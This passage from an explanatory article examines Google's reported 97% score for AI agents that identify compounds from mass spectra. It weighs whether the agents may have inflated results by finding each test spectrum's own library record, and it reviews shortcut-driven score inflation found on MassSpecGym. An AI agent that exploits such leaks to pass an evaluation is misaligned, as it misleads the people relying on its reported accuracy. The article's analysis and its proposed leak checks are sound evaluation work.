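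Developers still test new programs on the old contest spectra. In a comparison in *MS2MetGAN* (2026), a method did far better on the 2016 spectra than the best spectrum-only entries had done in the contest itself. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) gives corrected MassSpecGym scores for many programs. The two best are MIST, which predicts structural features from a spectrum, and GLACIER, which predicts a spectrum from a structure.

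| Test spectra | Method | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| CASMI 2016, spectrum alone | Best entries in the contest | just over 30% |
| CASMI 2016, other information allowed | Best entries in the contest | about 70% |
| CASMI 2016 and 2017, four sets | A method in *MS2MetGAN* | 84–88% |
| CASMI 2022, one set | The same method | 37% |
| MassSpecGym, formula given | GLACIER | 39.5% |
| MassSpecGym, formula given | MIST | 40.3% |
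| Google's 100 compounds | Gemini with the skills | about 97% |

The gap of nearly 60 points between the last row and the rest of the field is not a reliable measure of its lead. The method in the *MS2MetGAN* comparison scores about 50 points lower on the 2022 contest than on the older ones. Even on spectra from the same 2016 contest, it scores more than twice as high as the best entries that used the spectrum alone. Differences in the selection of spectra, the candidate database or the training data could all contribute. The 2016 answers were secret when the original entrants competed but have been public for years, so a later program may have trained on them.

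Google's test differs from these in its compounds, its filter for spectra with enough fragments, and probably its candidate lists. The skills also search reference libraries, while GLACIER and MIST rank candidates without looking for a stored spectrum of the unknown compound. Finding stored spectra for most of the compounds could alone explain a score near 97%. But easy compounds could also explain much of it, and nobody has published MIST's or GLACIER's scores on Google's 100 spectra.

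### Matching a spectrum to itself

Library matching is a legitimate method, and a laboratory that has a good reference spectrum should use it. A fair test compares two separate recordings of the same compound, which always differ a little. The two invented caffeine spectra in the earlier example scored 0.99, whereas a spectrum compared with its own library record scores exactly 1. Noise and impurities can't lower that score, because the record contains the same ones. If the test spectra are themselves library records, the test measures only whether the agent can find a file.

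The file would not be hard for an agent to find. MoNA has a public search page, bulk downloads and a query service for programs. It also labels each spectrum with a SPLASH, a short code computed from the peaks, so an agent could compute the code for a test spectrum and search for it as text. An agent could also use PubChem, though less directly. Asher and colleagues found that its pages show the five tallest peaks for some compounds with measured spectra, and an agent could compare those with the test spectrum even if Google had blocked MoNA.

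The press reports don't say whether Google blocked these routes in the internet-only or the skills condition, and the scores don't settle the matter:

- The models scored under 4% without any tools, so they had not memorised the spectra in training. Any leak must have come through searching.
- Self-matching would explain why three such different models tied at about 97%, but so would good scripts that do honest work.
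- The missing 3% doesn't prove that Google hid the spectra. An agent that could find every record might still exceed the one-hour limit or name the wrong mirror-image form.
- Argon and Carbon still made many mistakes with internet access alone. They may have had no access to MoNA, or they may have searched it badly.

It is therefore unclear whether the agents matched any spectrum to itself. Asher and colleagues disclosed that they gave their agent no reference library and screened every tool's output for leaked answers. Google may have taken similar precautions. Any self-match would appear in the log of the agents' tool calls with a similarity score of 1, or just under 1 if the agent had already removed the weakest peaks.

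### The Enamine REAL collection

REAL is short for "readily accessible". Enamine keeps a stock of chemical building blocks. The catalogue lists billions of molecules that its chemists expect they can make by joining a few of these blocks with well-tested reactions. Enamine doesn't make most of these molecules until a customer orders them.

Molecules built from blocks, such as the amide of methylbenzoic acid and benzylamine, often break at the bond that joins the blocks. Their spectra may be easier to interpret than those of natural products, whose rings and branches can break in more complicated ways. If so, part of the 97% reflects easy compounds rather than lookup.

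Compounds from the catalogue also share building blocks. Many other amides of benzylamine would give the same peak at 91.0542, so an agent could identify half of an unknown molecule from the library spectrum of a related compound. Deleting every spectrum of a test compound could therefore still leave useful clues in the library.

The press reports identify the collection and its host, but not who measured the spectra or when they were published. A better-documented set of Enamine compounds is in MSnLib, which chemists at the Czech Academy of Sciences recorded on a high-resolution Orbitrap instrument. *MsnLib multi-stage fragmentation mass spectral libraries* (2025) lists nine compound sets with about 60,000 entries in total. One is an Enamine diversity set of 10,240 compounds, and another mixes compounds from Enamine and a second supplier. The reports on Google's test don't mention MSnLib.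 Its compounds may well differ from those in the test, because suppliers normally keep the compounds in a diversity set in stock.

It is also unclear which other libraries include the Enamine REAL spectra. MoNA is independent of the similarly named MassBank (Neumann, 2025), so blocking MoNA doesn't block MassBank. Libraries also copy from each other. GNPS2's *Spectral Libraries* lists more than 2.9 million spectra, including whole collections imported from other community resources. If Google blocked only MoNA, an agent might have found the same spectrum elsewhere.

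### How shortcuts inflated scores on MassSpecGym

Google's test is too new for anyone to have audited it, but Liu and colleagues have audited the first year of results on MassSpecGym, a benchmark that some of them maintain. They found problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported scores, and measured how much several of the problems mattered.

The strongest example involves SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. The same molecule can have several correct SMILES: `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` and `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` are both paracetamol. In MassSpecGym's retrieval task, the right answers kept the formatting of the repositories they came from, while RDKit had rewritten all the wrong candidates in its own standard form, so the right answer often looked different from the rest. Liu and colleagues trained a program to spot this difference without seeing any spectra, and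 it chose correctly 99.66% of the time. Once they had put all the structures in the same format, it scored 8.20%.

| Cause of the inflated score | Inflated top-1 | Corrected top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, program that never sees a spectrum | 99.66% | 8.20% |
| Formatting, program that also reads the spectrum | 82.41% | 6.70% |
| Test molecules used in making simulated training spectra | 47.01% | 40.31% |
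| Extra training molecules chosen for their resemblance to test molecules | 18.29% | 9.05% |
| Faulty component copied from another project | 31.75% | 3.29% |

The first three rows are retrieval scores and the last two are de novo scores. In the last row, a widely reused version of MIST produced suspiciously good predictions when it processed spectra in batches. The auditors could not reproduce those predictions from the published training recipe, and the pattern resembled contamination with test data. Developers who reused this version would have had no obvious sign of a problem.

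Formatting can't explain Google's result if the agents had to find their own candidates, as the press reports suggest. Liu and colleagues tested a shortcut closer to what the agents did: from each list of candidates, they chose the one that PubChem's query service returns first. With the formula known but the spectrum ignored, this gave the right answer 49.98% of the time, compared with 3.06% for a random choice. It also beat MIST and GLACIER, which do use the spectrum. The shortcut probably works because chemists mostly measure common compounds, which PubChem tends to return first.

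This trick would probably work less well on made-to-order compounds, because few of them are common. Google could easily check this by counting how often PubChem's first result was right for the 100 compounds. The agent may have other cues, though. PubChem lists each compound's suppliers, so an agent that guessed where the spectra came from could favour candidates that Enamine sells.

Knowing the formula is another large advantage. On the version of the task that withholds it, a random choice is right 0.43% of the time. Discarding every candidate with the wrong formula raises this to 12.98% without using the fragment data. MIST improves from 32.14% with a predicted formula to 52.84% with the true one. If Google's prompt included the formula, its 97% should be compared with scores on the easier version of the task, which provides the formula.

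Liu and colleagues recommend replacing all the spectra with the same meaningless values and confirming that the score collapses. This check would reveal whether Google's agents relied on PubChem's order or on supplier names. But it would not detect self-matching. An agent needs the real peaks to find the stored copy, so its score would collapse whether it had been interpreting those peaks or just searching for them.

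### Why retrieval is still useful

One response to this criticism is that chemists need database lookup. Google noted when presenting the skills that many unidentified molecules are already in public databases and lack only a reference spectrum. An agent that reliably found them would be useful even if it never proposed a new structure. Google also seems comfortable with describing the task as lookup, since IT之家's summary of the announcement refers to frontier-level accuracy in "retrieval and identification".

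This is a good answer to the complaint that every test compound was in PubChem. Most compounds that chemists want to identify in a routine study may be there too, and a retrieval test needs the right answer to be in the database.

The molecules that Google pointed to don't answer the complaint about MoNA, because they have a database entry but no reference spectrum, while all 100 test compounds had both. Without a reference spectrum, a library search finds no direct match, and the agent has to infer a formula and rank candidates by their fragments. EconoTimes says Antigravity does this when no usable library spectrum exists. Unless Google hid the test spectra, the agents may seldom have needed to do this, and the 97% would be weak evidence of how well they can.

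Even ordinary library matching is arguably worth automating, because laboratories have thousands of spectra to compare and a dependable agent would save work. The task also isn't trivial, since file formats vary and Flash did badly with internet access alone. However, matching software already exists, and an agent would have to outperform it on new recordings, which contain different noise from the library's copy.

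### Removing the spectra

Google could settle the question by repeating the test on the same 100 compounds after removing their spectra from every source the agents can search. A new set of compounds might be easier or harder. PubChem would keep its structures, so the agents could still find the right one there, but they would have to identify it by interpreting the fragments.

Google would have to delete more than the 100 test records. A library often holds several spectra of one compound at different collision energies, so Google would have to delete every record whose InChIKey has the same first block as a test compound's. It would also have to remove the peaks shown on PubChem's pages and the copies in other libraries. Because the original records would still be online, the agents would need to work offline with edited copies of the databases. MoNA's bulk downloads make this practical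 for its own spectra.

The tools also need checking. If a skill uses a neural network trained on the Enamine spectra, the network could carry information about the answers even if Google emptied the libraries. Google would have to retrain the network without those spectra or replace it with a program such as MetFrag, which uses fixed rules to break bonds.

Three additional runs would separate the possible explanations:

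| Spectra the agents can search | How they could identify the compound |
|---|---|
| All, including the test spectrum | Find the stored copy |
| Other recordings of the compound, but not the test spectrum | Ordinary library matching |
| None of the compound, but some of its relatives | Database retrieval, with clues from relatives |
| None of the compound or its close relatives | Database retrieval from the fragments alone |

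The last run follows Liu and colleagues, who advise developers to exclude training molecules with a Tanimoto similarity of 0.7 or more to any test molecule if they want to claim that a program works on unfamiliar structures. With three models and three attempts per spectrum, the three new runs would take 2,700 attempts in total, as many as the original test. The second run would leave out compounds that have no other recording, unless Google measured them again.

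If accuracy stayed near 97% without any spectra of the compounds, the lookup argument would fail, because the agents would have identified listed molecules without reference spectra. If accuracy fell to around 40%, most of the original score would have come from stored spectra. The run with other recordings would then show whether the agents had been doing ordinary library matching or had needed the test spectrum's own record. If accuracy fell to 75%, chemists could expect about one wrong answer in four for similar compounds that PubChem lists but that have no spectrum in any library.

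## Whether the result extends to unknown molecules and real samples

All 100 compounds in Google's test had both a PubChem entry and a public reference spectrum. Chemists also want to identify molecules that have neither, usually in a mixture with many others. 杨 reports that, according to Google, a tandem mass spectrum can't distinguish mirror-image molecules or some close isomers, and the agent can't confirm the structure of a compound that no database lists.

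### Isomers that need another measurement

Chemists can often tell isomers apart by retention time, NMR or ion mobility, which is how fast an electric field pulls an ion through a gas. Compact ions travel faster than extended ones of the same mass.

NMR can distinguish the three amides of methylbenzoic acid and benzylamine from the last section. The isomer with its methyl group opposite the amide has a symmetrical ring, so it gives 11 carbon signals, while the other two give 13. Those two differ in the exact positions of their signals.

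NMR needs far more material than mass spectrometry, and preferably a pure sample, so it is rarely an option for a trace compound in blood. Retention time and ion mobility work on mixtures, but a chemist needs a pure standard or a good prediction to match each value to an isomer. *Illuminating the Dark Multi-Omes* (Patti, 2025) presents ion mobility combined with mass spectrometry as a way to identify molecules that conventional techniques cannot.

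Mirror-image molecules are even harder to tell apart. They leave an ordinary column together, drift through an ordinary gas at the same speed and give the same NMR spectrum in an ordinary solvent. To separate them, chemists must add something that is itself left- or right-handed, such as a column with a handed coating. The difference can matter a great deal, since the two forms of a drug can affect the body differently. The two forms can also smell different, as with carvone, where one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

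What counts as "identified" therefore depends on the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues found that FRIGID, one of the structure generators in Asher and colleagues' experiment, gets 9.05% of MassSpecGym's spectra right if only the bonds have to match, but 4.97% if the whole InChIKey has to match, including stereochemistry.

### Compounds in no database

For an unlisted compound, the agent narrows down the formula, labels the peaks and identifies parts of the structure that the fragments support. A chemist then has to complete the identification.

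If PubChem listed none of the three amides, the precursor at m/z 226.1226 would still fit C₁₅H₁₅NO plus a proton, and the agent could still label the peak at 119.0491 as C₈H₇O⁺. But that formula fits both a benzene ring with a methyl group and a carbonyl group attached and a benzene ring joined to the carbonyl through a CH₂ group. The peak at 91.0542 is C₇H₇⁺, which could come from either end of the molecule. Several structures would therefore still be possible even with both peaks labeled correctly.

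A database search almost always returns candidates, even when the compound is unlisted. Acikalin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS*, removed the right structure from PubChem for each of MassSpecGym's 17,556 test spectra. For all but 200 of them, PubChem still had at least one usable isomer. An agent that always reports its top candidate would therefore name a wrong molecule for almost every unlisted compound.

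The wrong molecule is often similar in structure to the right one. On NPLIB1, a smaller benchmark of natural products, Acikalin and colleagues took the five remaining isomers that best fitted each spectrum. In at least 73% of cases, one of the five was within three small changes of the right structure. Moving paracetamol's hydroxyl group to a neighbouring carbon is one such change. A near miss like this gives a chemist a good starting point, but it is dangerous if a report presents it as an identification.

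### How structure generators work

A structure generator tries to go further and write down the unlisted molecule itself. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-GPT*, describe a typical design:

1. An encoder, a neural network trained on spectra, reads the peaks and the molecular formula. It estimates the probability that the molecule has each of a long list of structural features.
2. The program turns these probabilities into yes-or-no lists of features. MS-GPT uses 20 different cut-offs, so it makes 20 lists.
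3. A language model trained on molecules instead of prose writes five structures for each list, which gives 100 candidates.
4. The program merges duplicates and ranks the rest by whether they have the right formula, how often they came up and how well they fit the probabilities.

In an invented example, the encoder reads a paracetamol spectrum and gives a benzene ring a probability of 0.95, a hydroxyl group 0.70 and a methyl ester 0.40. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the ring and the hydroxyl group. A cut-off of 0.3 also keeps the ester, but an ester and a hydroxyl group together need three oxygen atoms and the formula C₈H₉NO₂ has two, so the language model has to drop one of them. The program tries several cut-offs so that it doesn't rely on one reading of uncertain evidence. On NPLIB1, before a final round of training, this raised first-guess accuracy from 13.7% with the best single cut-off to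 15.9%.

The design splits the work in two because measured spectra are much scarcer than known structures. MassSpecGym has spectra for about 29,000 molecules, whereas MS-GPT's language model learned from about 100 million structures. This part of the training needs no spectra because a computer can work out the features of any known structure.

GEMS instead starts from up to five existing isomers in PubChem and repeatedly swaps their bonds without changing the formula, guided by the encoder's probabilities. It then ranks the results, with a bonus for structures it reached from several starting points.

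The encoder seems to be the weak part of both programs. Zhao and colleagues found that MS-GPT's accuracy rose sharply when the encoder's features were close to the true ones. Acikalin and colleagues raised GEMS's accuracy on MassSpecGym from 30.2% to 45.1% by ranking its candidates by the true features, which a chemist with an unknown molecule would not have.

### How often generators are right

In mid-2026 the best published first-guess accuracy on MassSpecGym was MS-GPT's 23.9%, which Asher and colleagues quote. A revision of the MS-GPT paper has since lowered the score to 10.2%.

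| Program | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FRIGID, earlier encoder | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| FRIGID, replacement encoder | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| MS-GPT, first published | 23.9% | 28.7% |
| MS-GPT, replacement encoder | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| GEMS, encoder released with FRIGID | 30.2% | 41.3% |

All of these programs received the correct molecular formula. Liu and colleagues recommend the replacement encoder after finding that FRIGID's earlier encoder had been trained on molecules chosen for their resemblance to the test set. MS-GPT's code also had an error in how it handled batches of spectra. Acikalin and colleagues fixed that error, retrained the program and still got 23.2%, so the encoder's training data probably explain most of the fall.

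GEMS has the highest score, published in October 2026, but it apparently relies on the same faulty encoder. If its accuracy fell in the same proportion as FRIGID's or MS-GPT's, it would be around 13% to 15%, though this is only a guess because GEMS uses the encoder differently. Acikalin and colleagues ran a stricter test that excluded every starting molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of 0.7 or more to the answer, and GEMS still scored 23.9%. But this test doesn't remove molecules similar to the answer from the encoder's training data.

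The lower figures are the better guide to accuracy on a new kind of molecule. Liu and colleagues found that generators are much more accurate on compounds with close relatives in their training data. In one case, a generator got the right structure from poorly predicted features because it had trained on a molecule almost identical to the answer.

The same caution applies to Asher and colleagues' agent, which identified up to 38% of undocumented compounds, meaning those that few papers had mentioned. All three of its generators used encoders trained on close relatives of the test compounds. The undocumented half was not very new chemically, since the median Tanimoto similarity to the nearest training compound was 0.82.

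A generator's first guess at an unfamiliar compound is therefore likely to be wrong about nine times in ten, even with the right formula. Google's 97% score doesn't apply to such compounds.

### What changes in a real sample

Laboratories normally record reference spectra from pure compounds at a reasonable concentration, whereas spectra from an extract are often mixed or faint. Google could leave out recordings with too few useful fragments, but a chemist analyzing a blood sample can't choose spectra this way.

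Ions that carry sodium instead of a proton account for 3,490 of the 17,556 spectra in MassSpecGym's test set, or about one in five, so an agent can't assume that every ion carries a proton.

Real samples also don't come with molecular formulas. Liu and colleagues point out that programs still have trouble predicting formulas for molecules that are heavier than 600 daltons or contain halogens such as chlorine, which are common in drugs and pesticides. Lacking the correct formula doesn't always reduce accuracy much, though. *MARLIN* (2026) presents a generator that isn't given the correct formula and reports 16.9% first-guess accuracy on NPLIB1, compared with 14.9% for FRIGID with a predicted formula. According to Zhao and colleagues, NPLIB1's test molecules resemble its training molecules, so it is an easier test than MassSpecGym.

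An instrument can detect tens of thousands of signals in one sample. Even if the 97% held, a study with 5,000 spectra would yield 150 wrong answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the 4,850 correct ones. Speed also limits which methods are practical. GEMS processed NPLIB1's 803 test spectra in about 3.3 minutes, while FRIGID took 26.2 hours in the same comparison.

### Agents on real samples

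*Agentic AI for Structural Elucidation and Discovery of Drug Metabolites*, a June 2026 paper, describes an agent that proposed structures for previously unidentified metabolites. Experiments later confirmed the structures. Google's test can't provide this kind of evidence because its answers were known in advance. However, the confirmed structures don't give an accuracy rate unless the failed proposals are counted too.

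Drug metabolites are also a favourable case. The body usually changes only part of a drug, so the chemist knows most of the structure before looking at the spectrum. For example, the liver attaches a sugar acid to paracetamol, which adds 176.0321 to its mass. The precursor appears at m/z 328.1027, loses that mass when it breaks and leaves the paracetamol ion at 152.0706. An agent that knew the patient had taken paracetamol could work this out even if no database listed the product, although the spectrum alone might not show where the sugar acid is attached.

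Forensic chemists can narrow the search in a similar way. *A new method could spot fentanyl variants no one has cataloged yet* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that researchers used machine learning to help predict chemical signatures for more than a billion possible fentanyls. Chemists can then compare an uncataloged compound's signature with these predictions, provided the compound belongs to the fentanyl family. However, the list of candidates is very long, and many of them are isomers.

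MSAgent, another system from 2026, gives its agent more than fifty tools. The number of tools is a poor predictor of how well it would do on new compounds, because in Asher and colleagues' experiment only the generators helped with undocumented ones.

Other systems combine several kinds of measurement. *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (2026) describes MACROS, a group of cooperating agents trained on 100 million simulated and 1.6 million experimental spectrum-molecule pairs. It accepts any combination of routine spectra and correctly identified real metabolites heavier than 500 daltons from simple NMR measurements. Chemists who worked with it were six times as fast and 40% more accurate. But because its metabolite results depend on NMR, it suits a handful of purified compounds better than the thousands of compounds with faint signals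 in an extract.

The two kinds of system could work in sequence, with mass spectrometry used to choose which compounds to purify. The Analytical Scientist's *From Spectra to Structure*, an interview with Tess Bevers of the company Novogaia, describes this use of predictions in the search for drugs. Only compounds with real potential are later purified and given a full structural analysis, so a wrong prediction wastes some laboratory time but doesn't end up as a finding.

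### When the agent should decline to answer

How much an agent helps with a real sample depends heavily on whether it recognises the spectra it can't identify. The published figures for Mass Spec Skills don't include how often it declines to name a structure, so the following example rests on assumptions:

- A study has 1,000 spectra, and 300 of them come from compounds in no database.
- The agent always names a structure for the 700 listed compounds, and 97% of those are right. This carries Google's score over to a real sample, which is generous.
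- Any structure it names for an unlisted compound is wrong, because it can only choose from the database.

| Share of unlisted compounds on which the agent declines | Structures named | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 679 | 321 | 68% |
| 50% | 850 | 679 | 171 | 80% |
| 90% | 730 | 679 | 51 | 93% |
| 100% | 700 | 679 | 21 | 97% |

The agent correctly identifies the same 679 compounds in every row, but in the first row almost a third of the structures it names are wrong. For 95% of the named structures to be right, it would have to decline to name about 95% of the unlisted compounds. Adding a generator that was right 10% of the time would help only a little. If the agent still never declined, it would get 30 of the 300 unlisted compounds right, and the share of named structures that are right would rise from 68% to 71%.

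A cautious agent will also decline on some compounds that it could have identified. If $d$ is the share of unlisted compounds on which it declines, $e$ the share of listed ones, and $a$ its accuracy on the listed compounds it does name, then:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{700\,(1-e)\,a}{700\,(1-e) + 300\,(1-d)}$$

Suppose a stricter threshold raises $d$ from 90% to 99% and $e$ from zero to 20%, while $a$ stays at 97%. The agent then gives about 20 wrong structures instead of 51, but it also loses 136 correct ones. A toxicologist preparing evidence for a court would probably prefer the stricter threshold, while a biologist looking for leads might not.

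Declining on unlisted compounds isn't enough if the agent also ranks listed ones poorly. With $a$ at 40%, close to the best corrected retrieval scores on MassSpecGym, 28% of the agent's answers would be correct if it never declined, and only 40% if it declined on every unlisted compound. To do better, it would also have to decline when several listed candidates fit about equally well.

To make this decision, an agent can check whether the top candidate leaves tall peaks unexplained, whether the runner-up fits almost as well, and whether repeated attempts give the same answer. None of these checks is conclusive, because a close relative of an unlisted compound can explain nearly every peak and rank first every time.

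Google could measure the missing rate by deleting some of its test compounds from an offline copy of PubChem and from the spectral libraries, then counting how often the agent still named a structure. It would need to delete many compounds for a precise estimate. If the agent correctly declined on all of 30 deleted compounds, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for its rate of false names would still be 11%, or 34 wrong structures among the 300 in the example. With 100 deleted compounds and no false names, the upper limit would be just under 4%, or about 11 wrong structures.

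Even a low rate of false names can mislead chemists, because they don't follow up results at random. Someone looking for new molecules will pick the surprising ones, and a wrong name for an unlisted compound is more likely to look surprising than a correct name for a common one. In the row with 730 named structures, 30 are false names for unlisted compounds. If all 30 ended up on a shortlist of 100, and 3% of the other 70 were wrong, about a third of the shortlist would be wrong, compared with 7% of all 730 names.
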